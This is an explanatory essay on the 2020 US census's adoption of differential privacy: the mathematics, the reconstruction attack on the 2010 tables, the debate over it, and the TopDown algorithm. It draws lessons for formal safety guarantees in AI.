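# What the US census dispute over differential privacy teaches about formal AI safety guarantees

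## Formal guarantees, differential privacy and the census

The US Census Bureau counts the country's residents every ten years. It must give the states detailed figures from that count, but federal law forbids it to publish anything that reveals an individual's answers. For the 2020 census, the Bureau tried to meet both duties with differential privacy, a method that adds random noise to statistics and provides a mathematically proven limit on how much the published figures can reveal about any one person. No earlier US census had used it. Alabama sued to stop it, and many demographers objected to the loss of accuracy. In June 2026 the Department of Commerce, the Bureau's parent department, banned it along with every other technique that adds noise.

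Differential privacy is a formal guarantee, meaning a mathematically proved statement that a system stays within a stated limit under stated assumptions. Some researchers want the same general kind of guarantee for artificial intelligence. Using differential privacy in the census changed data that people across the country relied on. Most of them had not asked for the guarantee, and they fought over it in public. Their dispute is evidence about what may happen when someone introduces another formal guarantee.

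### The parts of a formal guarantee

A formal guarantee starts with a property, which is a claim precise enough for a mathematician to prove or refute. The proof shows that the property holds under certain assumptions. For example, a structural engineer can prove that a beam will carry a given load if the steel has its rated strength. If the supplier shipped weaker steel, the beam may fall even though the proof is correct.

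Most guarantees also contain free parameters, which are numbers or choices that the mathematics leaves open. The engineer's calculation works for a load of one ton or ten, but it doesn't determine how much a school roof ought to hold. Somebody has to decide that on other grounds, such as cost or how much risk people will accept. The proof is equally valid if they choose badly, so it makes sense to ask who picked a guarantee's parameters and what they gave up.

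Proposals for AI have the same structure. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) sets out a design with three components. A safety specification describes mathematically which effects on the world are acceptable, a world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, and a verifier produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the model. To prove that an AI system will never harm a person, someone must first formally define harm and causation, neither of which Dalrymple and colleagues think is easy. The model must then capture every way the system's actions could hurt somebody. If it omits one, the system could hurt someone that way even though the proof is valid. Dalrymple and colleagues want proofs because testing can miss failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day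 of its release. The paper leaves the acceptable level of risk open and suggests that society should ideally decide it through collective deliberation. Much of this is still a research program. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that the next generation of AI agents should learn world models open to formal analysis.

### What the census publishes and what it must hide

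The census block is the smallest area for which the Bureau publishes data, and in a city it is often an ordinary street block. The average block had 29 residents in 2010, and some had only one, according to *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* by Census Bureau staff members Abowd and Hawes (2022).

Blocks are mainly used to build larger areas. States combine them into congressional and legislative districts, and cities and school boards do the same for their own maps. Congressional districts within a state must have populations as equal as practicable, so mapmakers need to know how many people live on each block. They also need the number of adults and the racial and ethnic makeup, because the Voting Rights Act of 1965 bars maps that discriminate against minority voters, and those figures are the evidence in disputes over whether a map does. Georgetown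 University's CCF, a health policy center, explains in *"Data Privacy" Concerns Could Mean Less Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) that the Supreme Court's April 2026 decision in *Louisiana v. Callais* made such cases much harder to win. The Bureau also uses census counts to produce its population estimates. Many federal funding formulas rely on those estimates, the Bureau adjusts its household surveys to match them, and governments at every level use the results for planning.

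The Census Bureau's duty of confidentiality comes from Title 13 of the US Code. Section 9, as quoted on the Bureau's *Title 13* page, forbids staff to publish anything from which a reader could identify the data that a particular person or business supplied. An employee who discloses such information faces up to five years in prison. Before the 1850 census, by contrast, US marshals posted each household's answers in the town square.

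Section 9 sets no numerical threshold for how sure an outsider must be about someone's answers before the Bureau has broken the law. Almost any statistic reveals a little about the people it covers, so the Bureau has had to work out for itself how much protection is enough.

Through the 1980 census, the Census Bureau relied mainly on suppression, withholding values from publication. In 1970, for example, it withheld tables that covered fewer than five households. Users disliked the gaps, and the Bureau realized that the gaps did not fully protect people. For the censuses of 1990, 2000 and 2010, it relied mainly on swapping, which exchanges the records of similar households between places.

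Suppose the only Asian family on a block consists of two parents and two children. In 2000 and 2010, every household whose members had answered the census had some chance of being selected for swapping, but this one had a higher chance because its members differed from their neighbors. If it was selected, the Bureau looked for another nearby household with four people, two of them adults, and traded the two records. The block's total population and number of adults stayed exactly as collected, but its figures on race, ethnicity and other characteristics could now be wrong. A reader who saw four Asian residents in the block's table could not be certain that they lived there. Swapping had left the redistricting tables unchanged in 1990, but from 2000 on it altered them too.

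The Bureau kept its swap rates and its definition of "nearby" secret. When Abowd and Hawes compared the accuracy of different methods in 2022, they still could not report how much error swapping had added to the 2010 counts of adults by age group, because that figure was also confidential. People who used these tables could not tell how much the data had been altered.

The Bureau stopped using swapping after its own researchers reconstructed individual records from the published 2010 tables, a technique called a reconstruction attack. In *Banning noise will be a disaster for statistical data products*, a June 2026 essay against the ban, Desfontaines argues that the Bureau chose differential privacy because it kept the data more useful than the other options that blocked the attack.

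### How differential privacy works

The definition of differential privacy dates from a 2006 conference paper. The journal version, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (Dwork, McSherry and colleagues, 2016), compares two databases that are identical except that one includes an extra person, called Alice. A method of publishing statistics is differentially private if any given result is almost as likely with Alice's record in the data as without it. A reader who concludes something about Alice from the published figures would very probably have concluded the same if she had never filled in the form. This holds however much the reader already knows, even if the reader knows exactly how the method works. An agency can therefore publish its algorithm, which it could not safely do with swapping.

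In symbols, let x and x′ be the two databases and M the publication method, which has to involve chance. M is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S].

The inequality must hold both when Alice is added and when she is removed. Epsilon (ε) sets how far apart the two probabilities may be. If it were zero, they would be equal, and nobody could learn anything about the data from the published figures. At an epsilon of 0.5, e^ε is about 1.65, so a result that has a 10 percent chance with Alice in the data has between about a 6 and a 16.5 percent chance without her. A smaller epsilon means more privacy and, other things equal, more noise. Changing Alice's answers, rather than deleting them, amounts to removing one record and adding another, so the bound is looser, with a factor of e^(2ε) instead of e^ε.

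Adding random noise to a count of residents can make the count differentially private. One person's presence or absence changes the count by at most 1, which Dwork and colleagues call the count's sensitivity. Their method adds a random number from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around a sharp peak at zero. The distribution's scale, which sets its spread, equals the sensitivity divided by epsilon. If epsilon is 0.5, the scale is 2 and the standard deviation, which is the scale times the square root of 2, is about 2.8.

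If the true count is 40, the published figure might be 43, or 38.6 before rounding. Removing one person lowers the true count to 39 and shifts the whole curve by one. A Laplace curve of scale 2 never rises or falls by more than a factor of e^0.5 over a distance of one. The likelihood of publishing 43, or any other figure, therefore changes by no more than that factor, which is exactly the limit in the definition.

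The noise will exceed 6 in either direction about one time in twenty, which would turn the 40 into something below 34 or above 46. The noise is just as large for a count of 4,000, because it depends on the sensitivity and epsilon, not on the number of people counted. A standard deviation of 2.8 is 7 percent of 40 and 0.07 percent of 4,000. The first reason the burden of differential privacy falls unevenly is that the same protection produces a relative error a hundred times as large in the small count. People in small places and small groups also stand out most, so they tend to have the most to gain from the protection.

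The same arithmetic for other values of epsilon gives a sense of the trade:

| Epsilon | Largest ratio between the two probabilities | Standard deviation of the noise | As a share of 40 | As a share of 4,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 14.1 | 35% | 0.35% |
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 2.8 | 7% | 0.07% |
| 1 | 2.72 | 1.4 | 3.5% | 0.035% |
| 2 | 7.39 | 0.7 | 1.8% | 0.018% |

The Census Bureau released about 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, derived from about 1.5 billion separate facts about people and households. Dwork and Roth (2014), in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*, state a general law that overly accurate answers to too many questions will destroy privacy, whatever the method of protection. Differential privacy lets an agency keep track of the loss of privacy through a property called composition. If the agency publishes one result with an epsilon of 0.2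 and another from the same data with an epsilon of 0.3, the two together satisfy the definition with an epsilon of 0.5.

Because epsilons add up, an agency can fix a total in advance, called the privacy-loss budget, and divide it among its tables and levels of geography. Suppose an agency divides a budget of 0.5 equally among ten tables. Each table gets 0.05, so the scale of the noise rises from 2 to 20 and the standard deviation reaches 28, which makes a count of 40 close to useless. But if each person falls into only one cell of a table, the agency uses that table's epsilon only once, however many cells the table has. And once the noisy figures exist, anyone can round, combine or reanalyze them without using more of the budget, provided they do not go back to the confidential records.

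Abowd and Hawes liken this accounting to the invention of double-entry bookkeeping, since outsiders can check the total without guessing what an attacker knows or how powerful the attacker's computers are. Their own agency built the system, but their point about checking is sound, because swapping offers no such total. The 2020 census used a close relative of the definition above, zero-concentrated differential privacy, with noise from a version of the bell curve instead of the Laplace distribution. Privacy losses still add up under that variant, and the Bureau still had to set a budget and divide it.

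### What the guarantee does not promise

Differential privacy does not stop anyone from learning about a group and applying what they learn to its members. Dwork and Roth give the example of a medical study that finds that smoking causes cancer. An insurer who knows that a man smokes may then raise his premiums. The study has hurt him financially, but it would have reached the same conclusion without his record, so by this definition it has not breached his privacy. Abowd and Hawes extend the example with an early American study that linked smoking to lung cancer deaths. It followed 187,866 men from 1952, and its findings affect the premiums of smokers born decades later, whose data it cannot have leaked.

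In the 1970s, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a stricter standard, under which a disclosure occurs whenever a publication lets someone determine a fact about a person more accurately than they could have without it. By that standard, the smoking study is a disclosure, and so is most useful research. Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor later proved that no limit on this kind of learning can hold regardless of what an attacker already knows. Differential privacy is a weaker guarantee that limits only how much a person's own record adds to what an attacker can learn.

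Census tables illustrate the difference. If a table shows that nearly everyone on a block is Hispanic, a stranger can guess that a particular resident is Hispanic and will usually be right. Differential privacy permits that inference, though some residents may still feel exposed by it. Title 13, which refers to data that a reader could identify, was law long before anyone drew the distinction mathematically. A proof cannot settle whether the property that Dwork and colleagues defined is the one the law requires, because that is a legal question.

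The guarantee also weakens for people who share information. For a family of four, the relevant epsilon is four times as large, so 0.5 becomes 2, and the limit on the ratio of probabilities rises from 1.65 to about 7.4.

The definition also assumes that the agency protects the original records, that its software draws the noise the proof describes, and that it accounts for every release. *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and Lefkovitz, 2025) warns of common pitfalls when organizations turn the mathematics into working systems. Buyers can also misunderstand the guarantee. NIST, the US standards agency that issued the guidelines, said vendors may guarantee that nobody could re-identify a person in a database, which is more than differential privacy promises.

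The mathematics leaves some choices open. Dwork and colleagues call epsilon "a parameter chosen by policy", whereas the sensitivity of a count is a fact about the count. The Bureau had to choose the size of its budget, how to divide it, and which counts, called invariants, to publish exactly as collected, such as each state's total population. Abowd, Ashmead and colleagues (2022) explain in *The 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System TopDown Algorithm* that the Bureau left the invariants out of the privacy accounting as a matter of policy. The budget therefore does not cover everything the Bureau released. A committee of Bureau officials set the budget and the invariants, and much of the later dispute concerned the results of those choices.

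### Main events, 2018 to 2026

Georgetown CCF gives the dates of the lawsuits.

- 2018: The Bureau tries out a prototype of the new system in its rehearsal for the 2020 census.
- March 2021: Alabama sues to keep differential privacy out of the redistricting data.
- June 2021: A federal district court denies Alabama's request, and the state drops the suit.
- August 2021: The Bureau releases the redistricting data, with noise.
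- September 2025: America First Legal, a conservative legal group, sues to invalidate the 2020 census results.
- February 2026: The group refiles its suit after a court dismisses the first version as too late.
- June 2026: The Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) takes effect and bans noise.
- July and August 2026: A court dismisses the refiled suit, and the group asks the Supreme Court to hear an appeal.

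## The evidence that the old protection had failed

The Census Bureau's case for abandoning swapping rested on a reconstruction attack, in which its researchers rebuilt individual records from the 2010 tables. They then tried to match the records to names. Several critics replied that the attack did little better than guessing. If they were right, census users were about to lose accuracy for little gain in privacy.

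The two sides often argued about different things. An attacker who can rebuild a record may be unable to name the person it describes. Even with a name, the attacker may learn only what anyone could have guessed, or something nobody minds others knowing. The evidence is strong that attackers can rebuild records, mixed on what they gain by attaching names, and thin on whether anyone is harmed.

The Bureau had worried about small blocks for years. In January 2010, the chair of its Disclosure Review Board pointed out that 40 percent of North Dakota's blocks contained only one household, according to *Declaration of John M. Abowd* (Abowd, 2021), court testimony by the Bureau's chief scientist at the time. Research on the attack began in 2016. When the Bureau chose differential privacy in 2018, it had results only for rebuilding records. The results on names came later. Until Abowd testified in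 April 2021, outsiders had little information beyond slides and tweets.

### Rebuilding the records

The fullest account of the attack is in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023). The researchers tried to recover each resident's census block, sex, age, race and Hispanic ethnicity from 34 of the 180 sets of tables that the Bureau published. One table counts the men and women in each age group on every block. Another gives single years of age for residents aged 20 or younger, and a series of tables counts residents of each race by sex and age. Other tables count Hispanic and non-Hispanic residents by race. The researchers also used tables for census tracts, which are larger areas made up of blocks, because those tables give nearly everyone's age in single years.

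For a very small block, anyone can combine the census tables by hand. One block in Yankton, South Dakota, had a single resident in 2010. The race table shows one White person, the table of White residents by sex and age shows one man aged 25 to 29, and the ethnicity table shows nobody Hispanic. Together, the tables describe him in more detail than any one of them does alone.

A block in Jefferson County, Alabama, had 16 residents. The census tables show one man aged 67 to 69, one White man in that age group, and no Hispanic residents. Anyone who knows that a certain 68-year-old man lived there can therefore infer that his census record lists him as White and not Hispanic. Only one set of 16 records fits all the tables for that block.

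For larger blocks, the researchers turned the tables into equations. In effect, the number of residents of each possible type, such as Black non-Hispanic women aged 30 to 34, is an unknown whole number. Each published count says that some of these unknowns add up to a known total. If n(s, a, r, h) is the number of residents with sex s, age group a, race r and ethnicity h, then the published count of women aged 30 to 34 gives the equation

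Σ n(female, 30–34, r, h) = published count,

where the sum runs over all races and both ethnicities. A commercial optimization program called Gurobi searched for whole numbers that satisfied all the equations at once, and the researchers kept the first solution it found.

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that a practically infinite number of solutions fit the tables. If another solution gives the same neighbor a different race, the attacker has learned little from the one the software found. Abowd and colleagues answered by calculating how far any two solutions could differ. They found only one solution for 70 percent of inhabited blocks, which held 97 million people, nearly a third of the population. Across the whole country, at most 20.1 percent of the reconstructed records could differ in any respect from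 the records behind the tables. An outsider can run the same check, since it uses only published data. Muralidhar's objection therefore fails for those 97 million people, though it still has some force on the remaining blocks.

These results treat age as a group, usually five years wide for adults. When the researchers compared their reconstruction with the confidential census file, 91.9 percent of the records agreed by age group but only 46.6 percent by exact age. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken*, a 2025 paper on swapping and differential privacy, points out that the reconstruction recovers the records as they stood after swapping. This is a modest obstacle, because the swapped and original files agree for 96.4 percent of people, although the figure drops to 74 percent on blocks with fewer than ten residents, where the Bureau concentrated its swaps.

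I think the critics largely concede this part of the argument.

 

Even Ruggles and Van Riper (2021), whose *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment* is the best-known attack on the Bureau's work, say that anyone can easily rearrange the main table into individual records with near-perfect accuracy if ages are given in five-year groups. The Bureau's own rules for releasing individual records in 2010 allowed only a 10 percent sample and barred identifying any area with fewer than 100,000 people. By that standard, the Bureau had published the equivalent of a file it would have refused to release.

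### Attaching names

The rebuilt records contain no names, so the researchers took names from consumer databases that the Bureau had bought from commercial vendors between 2009 and 2011. These databases list people's names, addresses, sexes and birth dates. The researchers worked out which block each address was on. For each rebuilt record, they looked for a person in the commercial data with the same block, sex and exact age. In a second pass, they accepted an age one year off. They removed each matched person from the pool so that nobody could count twice.

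At this point, the attacker has a name with a race and ethnicity attached, but the match may be wrong. The researchers checked each match against the confidential census file. They counted it as confirmed if the file listed the same person on the same block, with the same sex, race and ethnicity, and an age within a year. A real attacker would not have that file and would have to check a sample some other way, such as by contacting people.

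They also ran the attack using names, addresses, sexes and ages from the census responses themselves, leaving out race and ethnicity, to imitate an attacker whose outside data was as good as the Bureau's. The results below come from the 2021 testimony and the later report.

| Account | Outside data | Suspected matches | Confirmed matches | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 testimony | Commercial | 138 million | 52 million | 38% |
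| 2021 testimony | Census quality | 238 million | 179 million | 75% |
| Later report | Commercial | 166 million | 68.5 million | 41% |
| Later report | Census quality | 268 million | 208.5 million | 78% |

The later totals seem to be higher mainly because the researchers loosened the rule on age. In 2021 they allowed a difference of one year, but later they accepted anyone in the same age group. The reconstruction's agreement with the census file on exact age barely rose, from 46.5 to 46.6 percent. The researchers also added two tables on race, which raised the number of people on blocks with only one solution from 83 million to 97 million. They dropped one of the five vendors, but it had supplied no ages or sexes, and the number of usable commercial records stayed at about 287 million.

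Abowd testified that an attacker could correctly re-identify at least 52 million people and, after a little checking, would have a high degree of confidence in the results. That confidence is hard to reconcile with a method that was wrong 62 percent of the time on the same data, but Abowd answered that the attacker would know where to trust it. *Supplemental Declaration of John M. Abowd* (2021) reports that 72 percent of the matches were right on blocks with fewer than ten people, compared with 21 percent on blocks with 1,000 or more. Block sizes were public, so an attacker could concentrate on the small blocks.

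### How much of this is guessing?

Ruggles and Van Riper, of the University of Minnesota, objected that the Bureau had never compared its results with chance. They simulated 10,000 blocks of realistic sizes and filled them with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national distribution. They then drew 10,000 new combinations of age and sex and looked for each one on each block. Somebody on the block matched in 52.6 percent of cases.

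They added race and ethnicity by assuming that everyone belongs to the largest group on their block, which is right for 77.8 percent of people. Multiplying the two figures gives 40.9 percent, compared with the 46.5 percent the Bureau reported for its reconstruction. Ruggles and Van Riper concluded that the Bureau's elaborate method did not perform much better than a random number generator. They also noticed that it matched far more people on large blocks than on small ones, as one would expect from chance, since a large block is more likely to contain somebody of any given age and sex.

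Ruggles and Van Riper were right to demand a baseline, but their simulation overstates how well chance would do. If a block has one 30-year-old man, the simulation counts every random draw of a 30-year-old man as a match, while the Bureau's procedure could match him only once. The average also hides the results for small blocks. On blocks with fewer than ten people, random draws got age and sex right 2.6 percent of the time, while the Bureau's reconstruction got age, sex, race and ethnicity all right just over 20 percent of the time. Ruggles and Van Riper attribute the 20 percent to guessing one year out of a five-year age group. But an attacker with a commercial database already has the birth date, so the age group is enough to find the record. On those blocks, 74 percent of the reconstructed records were right when age was counted by group.

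Francis (2022) made a similar argument in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, claiming that the Bureau's reconstruction revealed nothing beyond what its statistics were meant to reveal. Jarmin and colleagues (2023) defended the Bureau in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, replying that Francis had compared its results, which were grouped by block size, with his own, which were grouped by how racially uniform the blocks were.

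In the most useful reply, Abowd and colleagues ran the missing comparison. They kept the same matches between names and records but replaced each reconstructed race and ethnicity with the most common combination on the block. With commercial data, this guess produced 76.3 million confirmed matches, more than the 68.5 million from the attack. With census-quality data, it produced 205.1 million, compared with 208.5 million from the attack. Ruggles and Van Riper were therefore right about the national totals. Most of the tens of millions of people in the headline figures match most of their neighbors, so an attacker could have guessed their race and ethnicity without their records.

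### People who differ from their neighbors

The totals look the same because they mix two kinds of inference. In a block with nine White residents and one Asian resident, someone who guesses "White" every time is right about nine residents and wrong about the tenth. If an attacker gets the tenth person right, the information very probably came from that person's own census form. Differential privacy limits this kind of disclosure because it would disappear if the person had never answered.

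Abowd and colleagues therefore looked at a group for whom guessing should fail. These people differed from the largest racial and ethnic group on their block, were the only person there of their sex and age group, and lived on a block with only one solution. There were about 3.4 million of them. The researchers also repeated the attack on 2010 data that they had protected in other ways. With census-quality outside data, the results for this group were:

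| What the attacker used | Suspected matches | Race and ethnicity right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction from the 2010 tables | 2.42 million | 2.30 million | 95% |
| Largest group on the block | 2.42 million | 0.06 million | 2.5% |
| Random guess in proportion to the block's groups | 2.42 million | 0.49 million | 20% |
| Reconstruction after swapping 5% of housing units | 3.19 million | 3.11 million | 97% |
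| Reconstruction after swapping 50% of housing units | 2.01 million | 1.57 million | 78% |
| Reconstruction after the 2020 system added noise | 0.67 million | 0.15 million | 22% |

This is the best evidence that the old protection had failed. Swapping was supposed to protect exactly these people, yet an attacker who found a match was almost always right about them. With the commercial data the Bureau actually held, the attack was just as reliable but reached fewer people, with 560,000 confirmed matches. Both numbers are far below 52 million and 179 million, but they are deliberately narrow. On blocks with fewer than 100 residents, about 23.8 million people differed from the largest group, and more than half of the attacker's matches for them were right.

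One weakness in the comparison is that the guesser ignores names. Surnames are a fair clue to race and ethnicity, and an attacker who has a person's address and birth date also has the surname. A guesser who used surnames would probably beat the 20 percent in the table, but seems unlikely to get near 95 percent with surnames alone.

Tests of the 2020 system show that its noise reduced this attack to roughly the level of random guessing. The theorem behind differential privacy does not promise that result because, as *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* notes, it does not cap the percentage of records that an attacker gets right. The 22 percent is a test result for one attack at the settings the Bureau chose. Abowd testified that while a successful attack proves that the data are at risk, a failed one proves very little, since someone may come up with a better attack.

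### Evidence from outside the Bureau

Anyone can rerun the reconstruction, because Abowd and colleagues published their code and the tables are public. But confirming the names requires the confidential census file. Everyone on the team was a Bureau employee or contractor when they did the work, so the most important figures come from people with a stake in the decision.

*Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction of Census Microdata from Published Statistics* (Dick, Dwork and colleagues, 2022) describes a different attack on the 2010 statistics. The method generates candidate records and ranks them by how likely each is to be real. Those near the top were often in the true data. An attacker could use the ranking to decide which records to check first. But the method misses many records, and the ranking does not give the probability that any particular record is real. The team worked outside the Bureau,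 though it included Cynthia Dwork and Aaron Roth, two leading researchers on differential privacy.

*Enforcing Demographic Coherence* (2025) credits this line of work with measuring the attack against a demanding baseline, a reconstruction by someone who already knows the full distribution behind the data. *An Examination of the Alleged Privacy Threats of Confidence-Ranked Reconstruction* (2023) questions whether the ranking is dangerous. It reports that when a rare type of record appeared in the reconstructions, it almost never existed in the real data. If so, the method mostly finds common types of people, who are the easiest to guess and the hardest to single out. The attack supports the claim that outsiders can rebuild records, but it adds little to the Bureau's finding about unusual people.

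Newer research covers a wider range of problems but has not settled the census dispute. *Generate-then-Verify* (2025) studies reconstruction from limited published statistics, and *SoK* (2026) covers attacks on synthetic data (artificial records that imitate real ones).

### From vulnerability to harm

A successful attack in the Bureau's experiment reveals a person's race and ethnicity. Ruggles and Van Riper argue that this information is not very sensitive and that much of what the census asks is already available from sources such as voter registration and property records. They find it implausible that anyone would spend the time and money to extract it from census tables.

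Abowd and colleagues respond that they used race and ethnicity only as an illustration. The 2010 tables also covered households, and the same approach might reveal that a couple is of the same sex, that a child is adopted, or that more people live in an apartment than the lease allows. The argument is plausible, but the researchers did not reconstruct any of these characteristics, so their experiment does not show how often an attacker would get them right.

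One simulation models a more serious harm, the exposure of transgender children. Flaxman and Keyes of the University of Washington presented it at a National Academies workshop, using simulated children in Texas whose recorded sex might change between the 2010 and 2020 censuses. With no disclosure avoidance, linking the two censuses exposed more than 6,000 children, or 38 percent of the transgender children in the data. When the attack used reconstructed records, children who had moved between the censuses were much harder to find. Because the children were simulated and the 38 percent figure assumes no protection, the result illustrates what could go wrong but does not measure how much harm the 2010 tables caused.

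Neither side has pointed to a real attacker who used the 2010 tables to identify people. The closest case in Abowd's testimony involves a different product, the Survey of Income and Program Participation, and nobody was hurt. Latanya Sweeney, a privacy researcher, told the Bureau about weaknesses in that survey's data, and the Bureau responded by adding more noise and delaying its reports of major events in people's lives.

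The lack of known victims is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because anyone who misused census data this way would have no reason to announce it. It still matters when weighing privacy against accuracy, because users can measure the loss of accuracy but nobody has observed the harm from misuse. Title 13 does not require the Bureau to make that comparison, since its ban applies whether or not anyone is harmed. The Bureau also cannot withdraw the 2010 tables, so attackers will still be able to use them, with better commercial data than the Bureau could buy in 2010.

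## How the promise was turned into published counts

To use differential privacy in 2020, the Census Bureau needed tables that hid each person's contribution but still had whole numbers of people and block counts that added up to county totals. It built the TopDown Algorithm, which Abowd and colleagues describe in their 2022 paper. The algorithm adds random noise to a very large set of counts and then adjusts the noisy counts until they are consistent with one another. The privacy proof depends on the noise. The Bureau made the adjustments so that people could use the data in the ordinary way, but the adjustments created a bias that the noise alone does not have.

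### Adding the noise

The algorithm starts from the Census Edited File, the confidential file in which the Bureau has already filled in missing answers. For the redistricting data, it sorts people by block and by four characteristics: whether they live in a household or in one of seven kinds of group quarters (such as prisons and dormitories), whether they are 18 or older, whether they are Hispanic, and which of 63 combinations of races they reported. That makes 8 × 2 × 2 × 63 = 2,016 types of person. With 5,892,698 blocks where somebody could live, the table has nearly 11.9 billion cells for about 330 million people, so at least 97 percent of the cells are zero. A much smaller table counts the occupied and vacant homes on each block.

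The algorithm then counts people at six levels: the nation, states, counties, tracts, block groups and blocks. Each area lies wholly inside one area at the level above. For each area, the algorithm takes the total population, the counts by race, the counts by age and so on, down to the 2,016 types, and adds separate noise to every count. The noise comes from the discrete Gaussian distribution, a bell curve restricted to whole numbers. The chance of drawing the number k is proportional to

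exp(−k² / 2σ²),

where σ sets the spread. For each count, σ² is 1 divided by the share of the privacy-loss budget that the Bureau spends on it. (The Bureau measures this budget in rho, the counterpart of epsilon in its variant of differential privacy.) Halving a count's share doubles the variance of its noise.

Using part of the budget for states and counties makes their counts much more accurate than adding up the blocks would, though it makes the block counts somewhat less accurate. Abowd and colleagues explain why with a simplified example. If the Bureau used the whole budget on blocks and gave each block's population noise with a variance of 1, the variances would add up to 5.9 million for the national total, a standard deviation of about 2,400 people. If it split the same budget equally among the six levels, every count would have a variance of 6 and a standard deviation of about 2.4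 people, whether it covered one block or the whole country.

*Evaluating Bias and Noise Induced by the U.S. Census Bureau's Privacy Protection* (2023) explains that the formal guarantee comes from adding noise to the counts. The proof requires noise of a known distribution and a complete account of the privacy budget. It does not determine which counts to take or at which geographic levels. The Bureau chose bell-curve noise over an earlier alternative because it produced smaller errors in the Bureau's tests. The Bureau drew the noise with an exact sampling method, since ordinary computer arithmetic can leave weaknesses in the protection. It estimated that the person and housing tables would need about 90 terabytes of random data.

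The results are the noisy measurements. Their errors average out to zero, and many of the measurements are negative. The Bureau could have published them without further processing.

### The counts it left exact

The Bureau exempted three kinds of count from the noise: the total population of each state, the District of Columbia and Puerto Rico; the number of housing units on each block; and the number of occupied group quarters of each type on each block. It still added noise to the number of people living in those homes and facilities.

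The state totals determine how many seats each state gets in the House of Representatives. Abowd and colleagues acknowledge that the Constitution strictly requires only that noise not change the number of seats, but Bureau officials thought exact totals were more transparent and practical. The block counts come from the Bureau's address list. The Bureau already publishes the number of addresses on each block so that local governments can help correct the list, so it treated those numbers as public. *Differential Privacy Meets Invariant Statistics* (2025) notes that the 2020 system had far fewer invariants than the 2010 one.

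Read plainly, the guarantee says that any published result would be almost as likely without Alice's record. This is not true of the state totals, which the Bureau published exactly. Suppose the census counted 600,000 people in her state. Without her record, the Bureau would have published 599,999. The probability of publishing 600,000 would drop from 1 to 0, which no finite epsilon allows.

A narrower guarantee still holds. *Geographic Spines in the 2020 Census Disclosure Avoidance System* (Cumings-Menon, Abowd and colleagues, 2022) defines it by comparing two databases that differ only in that one record has been replaced by another from the same state, with the group quarters still consistent. The published tables would be almost as likely if Alice's record had given a different race, age group or block within her state. The guarantee does not limit what the tables reveal about whether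 the census counted her in that state. To exploit that gap using the state total, an attacker would have to know about every other resident, so the practical loss is small. Exact counts for small areas are more dangerous, because an attacker might well know everyone else on a block.

For several years nobody had fully worked out how the invariants affected the guarantee. *Census TopDown* (2022) calls the algorithm's overall guarantees "poorly understood", and *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022), written to explain the protection in the redistricting data, leaves the invariants out. Noisy figures can usually be reworked without weakening the guarantee, but here the Bureau went back to the confidential records for the invariants. *A Refreshment Stirred, Not Shaken* proved that the algorithm's promise holds if all the invariants are taken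 as given, and that no finite budget is large enough if any of them is left out.

The same article identifies a second gap between the proof and the plain reading. The noise protects records in the edited file, where the Bureau sometimes fills in a missing record by copying a respondent's. If it copied Alice's record once, her answers appear twice, and her privacy loss, measured in rho, is four times the official figure.

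### Turning noisy counts into people

The Bureau's tabulation software reads a list with one row per person. Abowd and Hawes explain that the new system had to feed its output into that software. A list cannot contain −1.3 people, so the algorithm had to turn the noisy measurements into whole numbers of zero or more. Users also expected a figure to be the same in every table where it appeared.

The algorithm works from the top down, which gives it its name. For the nation, it looks for the set of non-negative numbers that minimizes

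Σ (adjusted count − noisy count)² / σ²

while respecting the invariants. Dividing by σ² gives more weight to the more precise measurements. A second calculation rounds each number up or down to a whole number. The algorithm then freezes the national figures and repeats the process for the states, which must add up to the nation, and so on down to the blocks. Solving for every level at once would be preferable, but the problem is far too large for current computers. For these calculations the Bureau used Gurobi, the same commercial program that its researchers had used to reconstruct the 2010 records.

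Finally, the algorithm writes one artificial record for each person in the adjusted counts, and the old software turns those records into tables.

| Step | Does the privacy proof require it? | Why the Bureau did it this way |
|---|---|---|
| Sort people into a table of counts | Partly: the effect of one record must have a known limit, but the categories are a choice | The redistricting tables use these categories |
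| Add noise at each level | Yes, though the shape of the noise and the levels are choices | Accuracy for large areas as well as blocks |
| Hold the invariants fixed | No, and it narrows the guarantee | House seats and the address list |
| Solve for consistent, non-negative whole numbers | No | Software and users expect them |
| Write out records and tabulate them | No | The tabulation software already existed |

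### How unbiased noise became biased counts

In a hypothetical area, 300 blocks have only vacant homes and 20 blocks have 50 residents each, for a total of 1,000 people. Each empty block gets noise of −1, 0 or +1 with equal chance, and for simplicity the populated blocks get none. About 100 of the empty blocks come out at −1, 100 at 0 and 100 at +1, so the errors cancel.

Raising the negative counts to zero leaves nothing to offset the imaginary residents in the blocks at +1, so the empty blocks now have about 100 people in total. If the area's total must stay at 1,000, the populated blocks lose the same number, or five people each.

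The Bureau's method of minimizing squared changes produces a smaller bias in the same direction. In this example it would subtract about 0.83 from every count above zero, including the false ones in empty blocks. The empty blocks would end up with about 17 people in total, and the populated blocks would lose 17.

The real table was much harder to handle than this. At the settings the Bureau finally chose, the formula for σ² implies noise with a standard deviation of about 3.2 in the count for each of the 2,016 types of person on a block, and nearly all the true counts were zero. Just raising the negatives to zero would have added more than 2,000 imaginary people to a typical block. The totals already fixed for larger areas prevented that, so the adjustments also removed a lot of error. The first measurement of a block's total population had noise with a standard deviation of about 89 people,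 but after the adjustments the average error was less than 5.

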